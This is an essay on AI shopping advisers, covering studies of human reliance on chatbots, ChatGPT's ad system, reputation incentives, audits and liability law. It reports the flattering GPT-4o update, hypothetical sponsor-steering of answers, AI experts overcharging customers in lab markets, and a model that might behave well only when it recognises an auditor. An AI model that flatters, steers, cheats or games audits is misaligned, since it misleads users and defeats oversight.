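People who notice that an AI's answer may be wrong don't necessarily know the right one. On the exam questions, participants also gave their own answers after reading the AI's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they changed the answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Few participants had any expertise in the subjects, just as most consumers have little expertise in products they rarely buy, such as mattresses.

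The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making* provides stronger evidence for following AI. In its experiment, 1,503 people in the United States were randomly assigned either ChatGPT or Google as their main tool and picked the best of three smartphones or three theme parks according to set criteria. In the theme park task, 59% of ChatGPT users chose correctly, compared with 39% of Google users and the 33% expected from guessing.

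Only 12% of ChatGPT users visited any other website, compared with 73% of Google users. Despite checking less, the ChatGPT users did better on the task. Participants still preferred Google for future searches, partly out of habit and trust. For a task like this one, that looks like underreliance on ChatGPT.

People also sometimes reject correct AI answers. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and had no time limit did not follow between 7% and 20% of its correct answers. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) suggests that such losses are common. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining the two tended to make results worse when the AI was more accurate than people, and better when people were more accurate.

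A buyer should therefore overrule an evaluator mainly on things she knows more about, such as where her back hurts and whether she sleeps hot. The evaluator probably knows more about foam. But the AI systems in these studies had no reason to mislead anyone, and the researchers had decided in advance what the right answer was. A record of good advice on theme parks is weak evidence that an evaluator will give good advice on mattresses when its provider earns $150 if somebody buys a particular one.

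### Searching without a menu

Advice can also be bad without containing an error, if it directs people to a poor set of options. Allu and Kagan tested this with residents of New York and New Jersey, who searched about 4,000 real events in New York City for the one they most wanted to attend. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three ways to search: filters for date and type of event plus a keyword box, as on most ticket sites; an AI chat window alone; or both.

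To measure how much people valued the event they had picked, the researchers had them choose between a ticket and various amounts of cash, up to $50. One person in 20 then actually received what she had chosen in one of these comparisons, so exaggerating could cost her money. The results for 362 people were:

| | Filters | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
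| Satisfaction with the event (out of 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Search time (minutes) | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Types of event searched (out of 3) | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalog | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Chose one of the first ten results | 49.0% | 62.8% | 52.9% |

Chat users took longer and liked their events less. The only statistically significant dollar difference in the full sample was between chat and the combined version. Filters alone and the combined version did not differ significantly on any of the main outcomes.

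The harm was concentrated among the 35% of people who said they had started with no particular event in mind. Among them, the estimated value of the chosen event was $15.89 lower with chat than with filters, and $21.14 lower than with chat and filters together. These estimates come from a model that allows for values above the $50 limit, so the differences in the amounts people stated were probably smaller. People looking for something specific did about as well with chat as with filters.

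The researchers asked people about their goals only after the search, so the interface may have influenced the answers. Someone who typed a request into a chat window might remember having a clearer goal than someone who browsed a menu. Only about 127 people across the three groups were open-ended searchers. The direction of the result is plausible, but the exact dollar figures are less reliable.

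Allu and Kagan offer two explanations. The first is that chat users couldn't see what was available, so they asked for what they already had in mind. One user searched for food events in a catalog that contained only music, sports, and arts and theater. A menu would have shown right away that there were none.

The second explanation is fatigue. Chat users spent an estimated 37% of their session writing messages and waiting for replies, compared with 3% for filter users, and then tended to pick something near the top of the list. The list ranked events by how closely they matched the wording of the request, so the first ten results for a request such as "something fun this weekend" are close to arbitrary. People who chose from further down valued their event about $4 more, but this is a correlation, and some of them may have been more interested in the task.

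Three models, from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.4, produced similar results, but all three received the same list of events from the same search system and differed only in the text they wrote around it. A more capable assistant might still help, for example by running several searches of its own or asking what the person enjoyed last time.

Adding chat to the filters did no measurable harm, but when people had both, 51% used only the filters. The combination may have been harmless largely because people could ignore the AI. The result is still useful to a shop deciding whether to remove its filter menus.

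### Why shopping teaches so little

Chat users were somewhat less satisfied with their events, but they had no sign that a menu would have led them to a better one. A mattress buyer likewise never sleeps on the mattress she rejected. If she would rate her own mattress 7 out of 10 and the rejected one 9, she will probably still conclude that the chatbot gave her good advice.

Shoppers learn little about an evaluator even from purchases that turn out badly, because honest evaluators also make mistakes. Suppose an honest evaluator recommends a dud 5% of the time and a steered one 10% of the time. A shopper buys 20 things a year on an evaluator's advice and stops trusting it if she gets two or more duds in a year. After a year, she has about a 39% chance of still trusting the steered evaluator and about a 26% chance of having wrongly abandoned the honest one. A steered evaluator would be even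 harder to catch if it recommended decent but overpriced products and no more duds than an honest one.

People do react when an error is obvious. Abbas, Junaid and Smerat surveyed 590 people from 15 European countries in a study published in August 2026, which Nordqvist (2026) describes in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*. Each participant read a scenario in which an AI assistant gave either accurate or false product advice. Those who read about false advice felt much more let down by the assistant, with an average score of 4.48 on this measure, compared with 2.18 for the others. Feeling more let down was associated with more checking, less trust, and weaker intentions to use the assistant again or buy the product.

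The study measured stated intentions rather than purchases. It also can't show how often shoppers would notice false advice on their own, because participants' scores suggest that the scenario made the error fairly obvious. The SUV buyers received a false figure with nothing to make the error obvious, and it didn't change their opinion of the tool.

People also seem to react more strongly to AI errors with visible consequences. Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026), in *AI hallucinations in tourism*, found that people's intention to follow an AI's travel advice fell further when an error came with bad consequences. A traveler will remember that an AI sent her to a restaurant that doesn't exist, but if it sends her to a mediocre one, she may not realize that a better one nearby had free tables.

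Trust therefore depends on how noticeable an evaluator's mistakes are, which makes it a poor guide to quality. Because of algorithm aversion, an evaluator that usually finds the best mattress but occasionally recommends a terrible one could lose more users than a worse evaluator that always recommends a tolerable mattress that is $300 too expensive.

### What helps

Payment and feedback widened the gap more than anything else in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but participants received the two together, so it isn't clear which of them worked. Payment alone had a modest effect in the experiment with the unreliable model, which suggests that feedback matters a good deal, although the tasks differed. Shoppers already have their own money at stake, but nobody tells them right after they order whether they chose correctly.

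A warning when the AI is unsure can partly substitute for this feedback. In a second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, 120 people used an AI tool to compare SUVs. For some, the tool highlighted figures in red when the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less. For others, it also highlighted the more certain figures in green. On the pair of SUVs where the tool tended to be wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red only, and 58% with both colors.

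The warnings worked by prompting people to ask again, mostly on the difficult comparison, where checking was needed. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives figures for people who began by asking for the complete comparison. With highlighting, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the previous, easier pair, and 15 of 31 did so on the difficult one. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 did on either pair.

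This checking was unusually likely to help because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the difficult pair. Anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. More than 40% of people who saw the warnings still chose the wrong car. A shopper who asks an ordinary chatbot a second time may get the same mistake in different words.

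People also became less confident in a model's answers when Steyvers and colleagues had it begin its explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure". In the cases where the wording matched the model's actual confidence, people were better at estimating how likely its answers were to be correct and at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, however. Unlike the SUV buyers, they had no second source to consult when they doubted an answer.

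Warnings based on a model's confidence are only as reliable as that confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current models are, on average, too sure they are right. They are most overconfident on difficult tests and often underconfident on easy ones. A system that used this confidence directly would tend to give too few warnings on hard questions and too many on easy ones. It also wouldn't protect people from being steered toward a sponsor's product, since a model can be quite certain that a sponsor's mattress is 12 inches thick and still have no good reason to recommend it.

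A general notice about how the assistant works seems to help even less. Some participants in Abbas and colleagues' study saw such a notice, and it did not significantly change how they reacted to false advice. Length alone can make an explanation harmful, because longer explanations raise people's confidence in wrong answers too. A short answer that gives one checkable fact, such as the mattress's weight limit, and the source for it would probably be more useful than a page of reasons.

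Showing people the alternatives helps when they search too narrowly. In the live-events experiment, people who could see the menu explored more types of event and asked for fewer things that weren't available. A general chatbot can't list every mattress, but it could show how many it considered and which types it left out. Asking for a comparison table, as in the flight tests, has a similar purpose.

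Another approach is to have people decide before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other designs meant to make people think. Across 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did. A likely drawback is underreliance, because people who have already committed to an answer tend to give advice too little weight.

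Buyers often turn to an AI evaluator because they have no product in mind, so they can't pick a mattress before asking. They can still write down their budget, the firmness they want and why they need a new mattress beforehand, then check whether the recommendation fits. This would expose a chatbot that talks someone with an $800 limit into spending $1,100, but not one that leaves out the best mattress at $800.

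An AI provider could build such a step into its product, but it might lose users. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

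## Whether reputation disciplines AI providers

An AI provider may lose some users by making them think harder and lose none by quietly steering them. An olive oil producer has reason to stay honest if customers who catch her cheating never come back. Whether the same threat restrains an AI provider depends on how often users would discover the steering and how many would then leave.

### The condition for honest advice

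Klein and Leffler assumed that every buyer abandons a firm caught cheating. Users of an AI evaluator may not, so the condition needs one more term. Let s be the share of users who leave after steering comes to light, and d the chance each year that it does. The provider earns a yearly margin of m on a user it doesn't steer, and D is now the extra it earns by steering that user for a year. Honesty pays if

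d × s × m/r ≥ D, which is the same as m ≥ rD/(ds)

For illustration, suppose m = $20, D = $10 and the interest rate is 10%. A user's future business is then worth $20 / 0.10 = $200, so steering stops paying once ds, the yearly chance of exposure times the share of users who would leave, reaches 0.05. If the chance of exposure is 20% a year and 10% of users would leave, the provider expects to lose 0.2 × 0.1 × $200 = $4 per user, which is less than the $10 it gains, so it steers. If 50% would leave, it expects to lose $20, and honesty pays. The threshold is the same whether the provider plans to steer for one year or indefinitely, because the odds and stakes are the same every year.

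Customers who leave also have to stay away. If they come back after two years, each one costs the provider about $35 instead of $200, and ds has to reach 0.29.

ChatGPT still earns little advertising revenue per person. Its total ad revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which is at most about a dollar a year for each weekly user. OpenAI aims for $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). With 1.2 billion users, $100 billion would be about $83 each.

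Growth on that scale would give OpenAI much more to lose, since honest advertising revenue is part of m. It would also bring in more advertisers worth favoring, which would raise D. The condition depends on the ratio of D to m, so if both double, the provider is as tempted as before.

### How ChatGPT's advertising works

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, on ChatGPT's free plan and its low-cost Go plan. It promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that every ad is labeled and separate from the answer.

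OpenAI says it chooses ChatGPT's ads in a separate step from writing the answer. Advertisers set budgets and bids, and can supply hints about the conversations their ad would suit. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a language model interprets what the user wants from the conversation so far. The ads then compete in what *CHO-Bench* (2026) calls a relevance-weighted second-price auction, and the winner appears below the answer.

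Suppose the auction multiplies each bid by a relevance score. One mattress company bids $4.00 per click with a relevance of 0.5, which gives 2.00. Another bids $2.50 with a relevance of 0.9, which gives 2.25, so it wins. The winner pays only what it needed to beat its rival, which is 2.00 / 0.9, or about $2.22 per click.

If the answer takes no account of this auction, the company has bought only a space below the advice. But the ad and the answer share a screen, and OpenAI reports that most campaigns now use bids per click or bids optimized for outcomes. An answer that criticizes the advertised mattress therefore means fewer clicks for OpenAI, so avoiding such criticism is one way OpenAI could gain from steering its answers.

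ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that it had 20,000 advertisers in late August. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI has also started to test Sponsored Agents, which it announced in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. People who click an ad can chat with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. This resembles the labeled persuasion in the e-book experiment, where more than half of people still chose a sponsored title. OpenAI can do this without literally breaking its promise, because the sponsored agent's words aren't ChatGPT's answer.

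OpenAI has already loosened other limits on ads in ChatGPT. During the February test, ads could not appear near topics such as health, and only logged-in users saw them. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. Logged-out users have also begun to see ads, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users*.

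None of this broke a promise, since OpenAI had presented those limits as part of a test. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) noticed at the launch that the company reserved the right to add new formats and ways of buying ads, and expected it to do so. Breaking the promise of answer independence would be much harder to excuse, because OpenAI lists it among the things that "will always remain true".

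### What outsiders can check

A ChatGPT user doesn't see the answer she would have got if OpenAI sold no advertising. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between the two. For a product x, a user u and a conversation c, the influence of a commercial intervention π is

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Users and outside researchers can estimate the chance that the evaluator recommends the product when the intervention is in place, but not the chance that it would do so without the intervention. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that labeling the ads doesn't solve this, because users still can't check whether the company has tweaked the answer.

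Outsiders can check what appears on the screen. Emma Lurie and three colleagues published the first audit of ChatGPT's ads in August 2026 (discussed in Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Brookings Institution, 2026). According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers, which confirms the part of OpenAI's commitment that outsiders can see. Pouryousef and colleagues knew of no other audit of ads in a chatbot that the public uses.

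The audit also found that accounts from poorer areas were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income. Compounded over a $50,000 difference, the odds for an account from the richer area were roughly 64% lower (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The researchers couldn't tell why, and they don't present the finding as evidence that OpenAI targets poorer people.

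SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports that in 96.37% of ad placements, the advertiser was not among the sources that the answer cited. So buying an ad evidently doesn't get a company cited. Ads could still affect recommendations, because ChatGPT can recommend a mattress without citing the company that makes it. A better test would compare how often ChatGPT recommended the mattress before and after the company started advertising.

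Advertisers could make this comparison without OpenAI's help. A mattress company could switch its campaign on and off in randomly chosen weeks and ask ChatGPT the same questions throughout. The company would need a large sample because ChatGPT's answers vary so much, and the test would miss a general bias, such as one towards expensive products. The company also has little reason to publish the result, because if advertising did make ChatGPT recommend its mattresses more often, it would probably rather keep buying ads.

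OpenAI reports that the ads have had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence against steering, because people in the earlier experiments mostly failed to notice it.

### Who gets the blame

If steering leaves someone with a bad mattress, she may blame the mattress company or the shop that delivered it, or assume the chatbot made an honest mistake. If she used a shop's assistant that runs on another company's model, she may not know which company told it to steer her.

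Even specialists struggle to determine who is responsible for an ad. Pouryousef and colleagues couldn't establish who had inserted 41.7% of the ads they examined in the outside tools that AI agents use. Responsibility is clearer for the ads in ChatGPT. Advertisers can buy them through agencies and other partners, but according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, the company's own system controls all delivery decisions.

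Large providers can't easily escape their record by changing their names, because a name like ChatGPT is worth too much to abandon. But the models behind the name change, so evidence about their recommendations goes out of date. A provider can answer a damaging study by saying it has since replaced the model, and the finding may well no longer apply. Updates can also hide steering. They already shift purchases between brands, as in the ACES shop, so if a provider introduced a preference for sponsors along with a new model, it would look like any other side effect.

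### Agents that can start again

A small shopping agent would lose much less than OpenAI by abandoning its name. *Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta and colleagues, divides an agent's reputation into level, which is how good its record is, and maturity, which is how much evidence supports that record. An agent with five perfect reviews has the same level as one with 5,000, but the agent with 5,000 gets more business. An agent that cheats takes part of the money it handles, destroys its record and starts again from a worse position.

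Suppose an agent could keep $25,000 of its customers' money. Its current identity is worth $40,000 in future profits, while a new one would be worth $22,000 and cost $1,000 to set up. Cheating and switching identities would cost the agent $40,000 − $22,000 + $1,000 = $19,000, which is less than the $25,000 it would gain, so it cheats. When newcomers can win business more easily, a new identity is worth more, and the agent has less reason to protect its old one.

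A deposit of more than $6,000 that the agent forfeits if it cheats would change the result. If that money could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, the deposit costs an honest agent $600 a year. Gatta and colleagues point out that this cost can also affect how hard an honest agent works.

The paper applies the model to agents that trade on blockchains, where a public registry can record an agent's history without revealing who owns it. According to the paper, the model applies wherever reputation brings in business and an identity is easy to replace.

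Deposits look impractical at ChatGPT's scale. In the illustrative case where the chance of exposure is 20% and 10% of users leave, the expected reputational cost is $4 per user, against a gain of $10. A deposit would have to make up the other $6. With a 20% chance of forfeiture, it would need to be $30 per user, or $36 billion for 1.2 billion users. Somebody would also have to decide when the provider had forfeited it.

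### How easily users can leave

Trying another assistant takes a few minutes and often costs nothing. The rivals also offer a real choice about advertising. Qiu and Mei collected the companies' own descriptions as of May 2026:

| Assistant | What the company says about advertising |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labeled ads below answers on the Free and Go plans, none on the other paid plans |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation |
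| Google AI Overviews | Ads above or below the summary and, in some countries, within it |
| Meta AI | Conversations may shape the ads people see on Meta's platforms; no mention of paid placement in the chat |
| Perplexity | Users can buy products in the app, but sellers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads, and no product placements that the user didn't ask for |

Google treats its Gemini app differently from its search summaries. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in January Google insisted it had no current plans for ads in the app. By spring, Search Engine Land was reporting that Google had not ruled them out. Amazon differs from these companies because it earns money from sales as well as from sponsored listings in its shop, so it can profit from an assistant that steers shoppers even if no advertiser pays for the answer.

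Anthropic's promise is easier to check than OpenAI's, because users would see any ad in Claude, whereas OpenAI could break its promise without any visible change. Without advertisers, Anthropic also has much less to gain from steering users. But it could change its policy, and the absence of ads doesn't prove that a model has no commercial preferences.

Other factors also keep users from leaving. An assistant that has stored details of a user's bad back and last three purchases is more useful to her than a new one without that information. Google's summaries appear by default, so avoiding them may mean giving up Google's search engine. A ChatGPT user tired of ads can upgrade to an ad-free plan, which brings OpenAI more money and doesn't count towards s, because s includes only users who leave for another company.

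There is little evidence on how many users would leave a provider that steered them. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), and more than 1.2 billion by October, so its ads haven't caused a net loss of users. But the growth could hide some departures over the ads, and it doesn't show how users would respond to proof that OpenAI was steering them.

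Subscriptions strengthen reputational discipline, but mainly for people who already have more protection. Suppose a provider's margin is $100 a year on a subscriber and $5 on a free user, and it gains $10 from steering either one. To deter steering, ds has to reach only 0.01 for the subscriber but 0.20 for the free user. ChatGPT had over 50 million subscribers in early 2026, or about one for every 18 weekly users. OpenAI shows ads to people on its free and cheapest plans, where it probably has the least to lose.

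Removing the ads might not help those people much either. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a provider that offers both free and paid plans. A limit on advertising makes the free plan less annoying but also reduces the revenue that pays for a better model. In one of its examples, consumers do best with a moderate limit.

### Experiments with AI experts

Laboratory markets can also test whether AI advisers behave honestly when buyers can't judge their work. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a standard game in which four customers choose among four experts. Each customer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the expert can tell which, much as a mechanic knows what a car needs and its owner doesn't. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is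 worth 10 to the customer. A customer who stays out of the market keeps 1.6.

With no rules, a purely selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. A customer who expects this has an even chance of having her problem solved, which is worth 5 to her on average, so the most she will pay, in whole numbers, is 3. She ends up with 2 and the expert with 1. The big problems go unsolved, although solving one would be worth 10 and cost 6.

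People usually do better than this prediction because human experts are more honest, and customers more trusting, than the theory assumes. AI experts did worse, and no transactions succeeded when AI models played both roles and nobody had to guarantee the result. Human customers were generally less willing to approach AI experts than human ones. The AI experts still earned more than human experts, at the customers' expense, which gives sellers a reason to use them.

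The outcome improved when human experts could delegate their decisions to an AI and choose its goal, but only if customers could see that goal. Many experts told the AI to maximize the total benefit to both sides, and many others told it to serve only the expert. When the goal was visible, large numbers of customers chose experts whose AI was set to benefit both sides, and these markets outperformed those with only human experts.

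OpenAI also discloses a goal when it promises answers based on what is most helpful to the user. Customers in the experiment saw the goal the AI had actually received, whereas ChatGPT's users have to take OpenAI's word for it. A dishonest provider that made the same promise would therefore attract them just as well.

Erlei and Meub (2026) tested the effect of reputation in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. GPT-5.1 played all the experts and customers for 16 rounds, and in some markets customers could recognize experts they had dealt with before. This often reduced undertreatment and overcharging slightly, but it tended to increase unnecessary treatment and had no consistent effect on overall welfare. The experts' instructions mattered far more. Telling them to care about fairness or the total benefit nearly eliminated undertreatment, while selfish experts kept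 cheating.

The test made it hard for reputation to work, because customers couldn't warn one another and everybody knew when the game would end. In theory, a known end undermines good behavior from the start, as a known closing date does for a firm. But the AI customers also chose mainly by low prices and paid little attention to what the experts had to gain by cheating. If people delegate their choice of adviser to agents like these, dishonest advisers may lose less business than they would with human customers.

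### When exposure changed a provider's conduct

The clearest case of exposure changing a provider's behavior is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update, released on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter people and agree with bad ideas. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt that something was off.

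This shows that a provider can respond to embarrassment very quickly. But flattery is visible in a single conversation, everybody could see that OpenAI was responsible, and going back to the previous version was easy. A user can see when a chatbot calls her silly business plan brilliant, but she has no evidence when it leaves the best mattress out of its recommendations. OpenAI also acted too soon for the case to show how many users would have left.

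Training on user approval helped make an OpenAI model flattering, without anyone at the company having to intend it. Training on clicks or completed sales could similarly lead a shopping model to prefer profitable products.

### How strong the discipline is

There is a good case that reputation already restrains the large providers. OpenAI's revenue goals depend on people continuing to bring it their decisions, and proof that it had sold influence over its answers would be widely reported. Rivals without ads would use the story in their marketing. Politicians are watching too. *Monetizing Intelligence* notes that in 2026 Senator Edward Markey questioned seven major AI companies about their advertising safeguards.

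Secret steering may also earn providers less extra money than it seems, because advertisers can already buy labeled ads. If steering added only $2 a year per user instead of $10, the chance of exposure multiplied by the share of users who would then leave would need to reach only 0.01 to deter it. A 20% chance of exposure would be enough even if just 10% of users left.

The history of other evaluators is less encouraging. The credit rating agencies kept nearly all of their market share after a far more costly failure. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* quotes Google's founders, who once wrote that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Google now gets most of its revenue from ads. Its users largely stayed, which could mean that Google kept their trust honestly or that they had no good way to judge its results.

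The threat of exposure is probably strong enough to stop a large provider from selling recommendations outright. Such a scheme would involve contracts, and any advertiser or employee who knew of it could reveal it. The threat is much weaker against small biases that build up through training or product design, because no outsider can see the comparison that would expose them. Most of the uncertainty is about d, the chance of exposure. If d is 0.01, ds can't reach 0.05 even if every user would leave (s = 1).

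### Independent audits and choice profiles

An auditor with access to the provider's systems could ask the live model the same questions with the advertising system on and off and compare the answers, which outsiders can't do. Turning off the ads wouldn't remove a preference that training had built into the model, so to catch one she would also need to know what the provider had rewarded during training.

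Access alone wouldn't make the audit trustworthy. In Gujarat, factory auditors began reporting honestly after a third party assigned and paid them and other people re-checked their readings. An AI provider that hires its own auditor could likewise choose a lenient one. The provider could also learn to recognize the auditor's questions and behave well only when answering them, so the auditor would need test accounts that look like ordinary users'.

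Outsiders can partly check an evaluator without inside access by publishing a choice profile, which would show how it responds to price, ratings, position and sponsorship in a standard test, much as the ACES experiment did for a few models. Testers could measure, for instance, how much more often the evaluator picks a product from a company that advertises with the evaluator's provider than an identical product from a company that doesn't. They would need to repeat the test after every major update, and providers might tune their models to do well on a familiar test.

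Few mattress buyers would read such a table. eBay buyers mostly ignored details that were one click away, so a profile would probably need to appear as a simple score where people choose an assistant. Journalists and consumer groups could use the full version.

Frequent audits could make up for users' reluctance to leave. Suppose an audit catches steering four times out of five. If the provider is audited every year, d is 0.8, and ds is 0.08 even if only 10% of users would leave, which is enough in the $20 example. If audits happen in only half of years and nothing else exposes steering, ds falls to 0.04, which is too low. Comparable profiles might also increase the share who leave, because a user who learned that her assistant favored advertisers could see in the same table which assistants didn't.

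## Legal liability for bad AI recommendations

Courts and regulators can punish an AI provider even if none of its users leave. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a safe heater for a small bedroom. It recommends a $60 model, which she buys on another company's marketplace. The thermostat fails, and the heater catches fire and burns her arm. A journalist later discovers that the manufacturer was paying the AI provider $15 for each heater sold on the chatbot's recommendation.

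The buyer has a strong claim for the burn, at least against the manufacturer. Her claim for the biased advice is much weaker.

### The seller and the marketplace

In most US states, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the product causes, even if the company was careful. Suppose a chatbot recommends a heater, and the heater starts a fire that injures the buyer. She has to prove that a defect in the heater caused the fire. Her reason for choosing the heater makes no difference, so the chatbot's recommendation barely matters to her claim against the seller.

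An AI recommender's liability matters more if the manufacturer is a small foreign company with no insurance, because an injured buyer then needs somebody else to sue. US courts disagree about whether online marketplaces are liable for defective products that other companies sell through them. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court ruled that Amazon could be liable for a defective laptop battery that another company had sold through its site. A year later, the Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon v. McMillan*, a case about a remote control, because Amazon had never owned the remote.

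### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known early case about a chatbot's advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied for the discount and didn't get it.

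To win a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care
- the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading
- Air Canada had been negligent in making it
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it
- this reliance had caused a loss

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission", and rejected it. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 with the discount, and won the C$650.88 difference, plus interest and fees.

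The *Moffatt* decision carries little legal weight. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal isn't a court, and the law professor Steve Hedley (2024) called its analysis rather superficial in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it didn't produce.

The heater buyer would have more trouble proving the same five points. Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's own policy, which the airline could easily have checked. The AI provider compared heaters that other companies make, and perhaps nobody knew about the faulty thermostat. The provider also sold her nothing, so it's less clear that it owed her a duty of care.

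### Advice from a company that doesn't sell the product

The closest American precedent is *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), in which a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, because it had endorsed the shoes for its own profit and encouraged shoppers to rely on the seal. A seller could be liable without proof of carelessness, but the court declined to apply that rule to the publisher.

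In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after consulting an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court ruled that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that its publisher had no duty to check them.

A chatbot whose provider earns $15 from each heater looks more like the magazine than the encyclopedia, but the payment alone doesn't prove that the provider was careless about safety. The buyer's case would be much stronger if a recall notice or a dozen reports of fires had been online when she asked, because a reasonable check would have found them.

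The heater buyer could also argue that the chatbot is itself a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. A bad recommendation is hard to classify under this distinction, because the buyer would blame the way the provider built its ranking, and the provider would reply that her complaint was about the chatbot's words.

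In another lawsuit over a chatbot's advice, a Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a delay in treatment that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In a suit over a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Its argument about knowledge would be weaker in the heater case if the provider had chosen to promote that heater.

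### Section 230 and disclaimers

An American AI provider might also try to rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. The protection doesn't extend to content that a service helps to create. The provider has a reasonable argument for protection if the chatbot quotes a customer's review word for word. That argument is weaker if the chatbot reads 40 reviews and writes that the heater is "very safe to leave on overnight", because the provider's own model wrote that sentence.

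No ruling has settled how the law applies to AI answers, and how it applies to ranking is also uncertain. An earlier decision protected Facebook's recommendations, but in 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations of other people's videos were TikTok's own expression. A provider could therefore lose protection for what its chatbot writes and still claim it for choosing which reviews to show.

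Section 230 may also protect companies less than it used to. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in a social media case that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from lawsuits. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objects that the law's main benefit was getting bad cases dismissed as early as possible. If companies have to fight cases for longer, both injured buyers and people with weak claims may get better settlements.

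Google is already defending a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI. A judge refused to dismiss the case in July, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), but that doesn't mean Starbuck will win. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the difficulty of proving actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It is hard to prove what a company knew about one sentence from its model. A heater buyer suing for negligence would only need to show carelessness.

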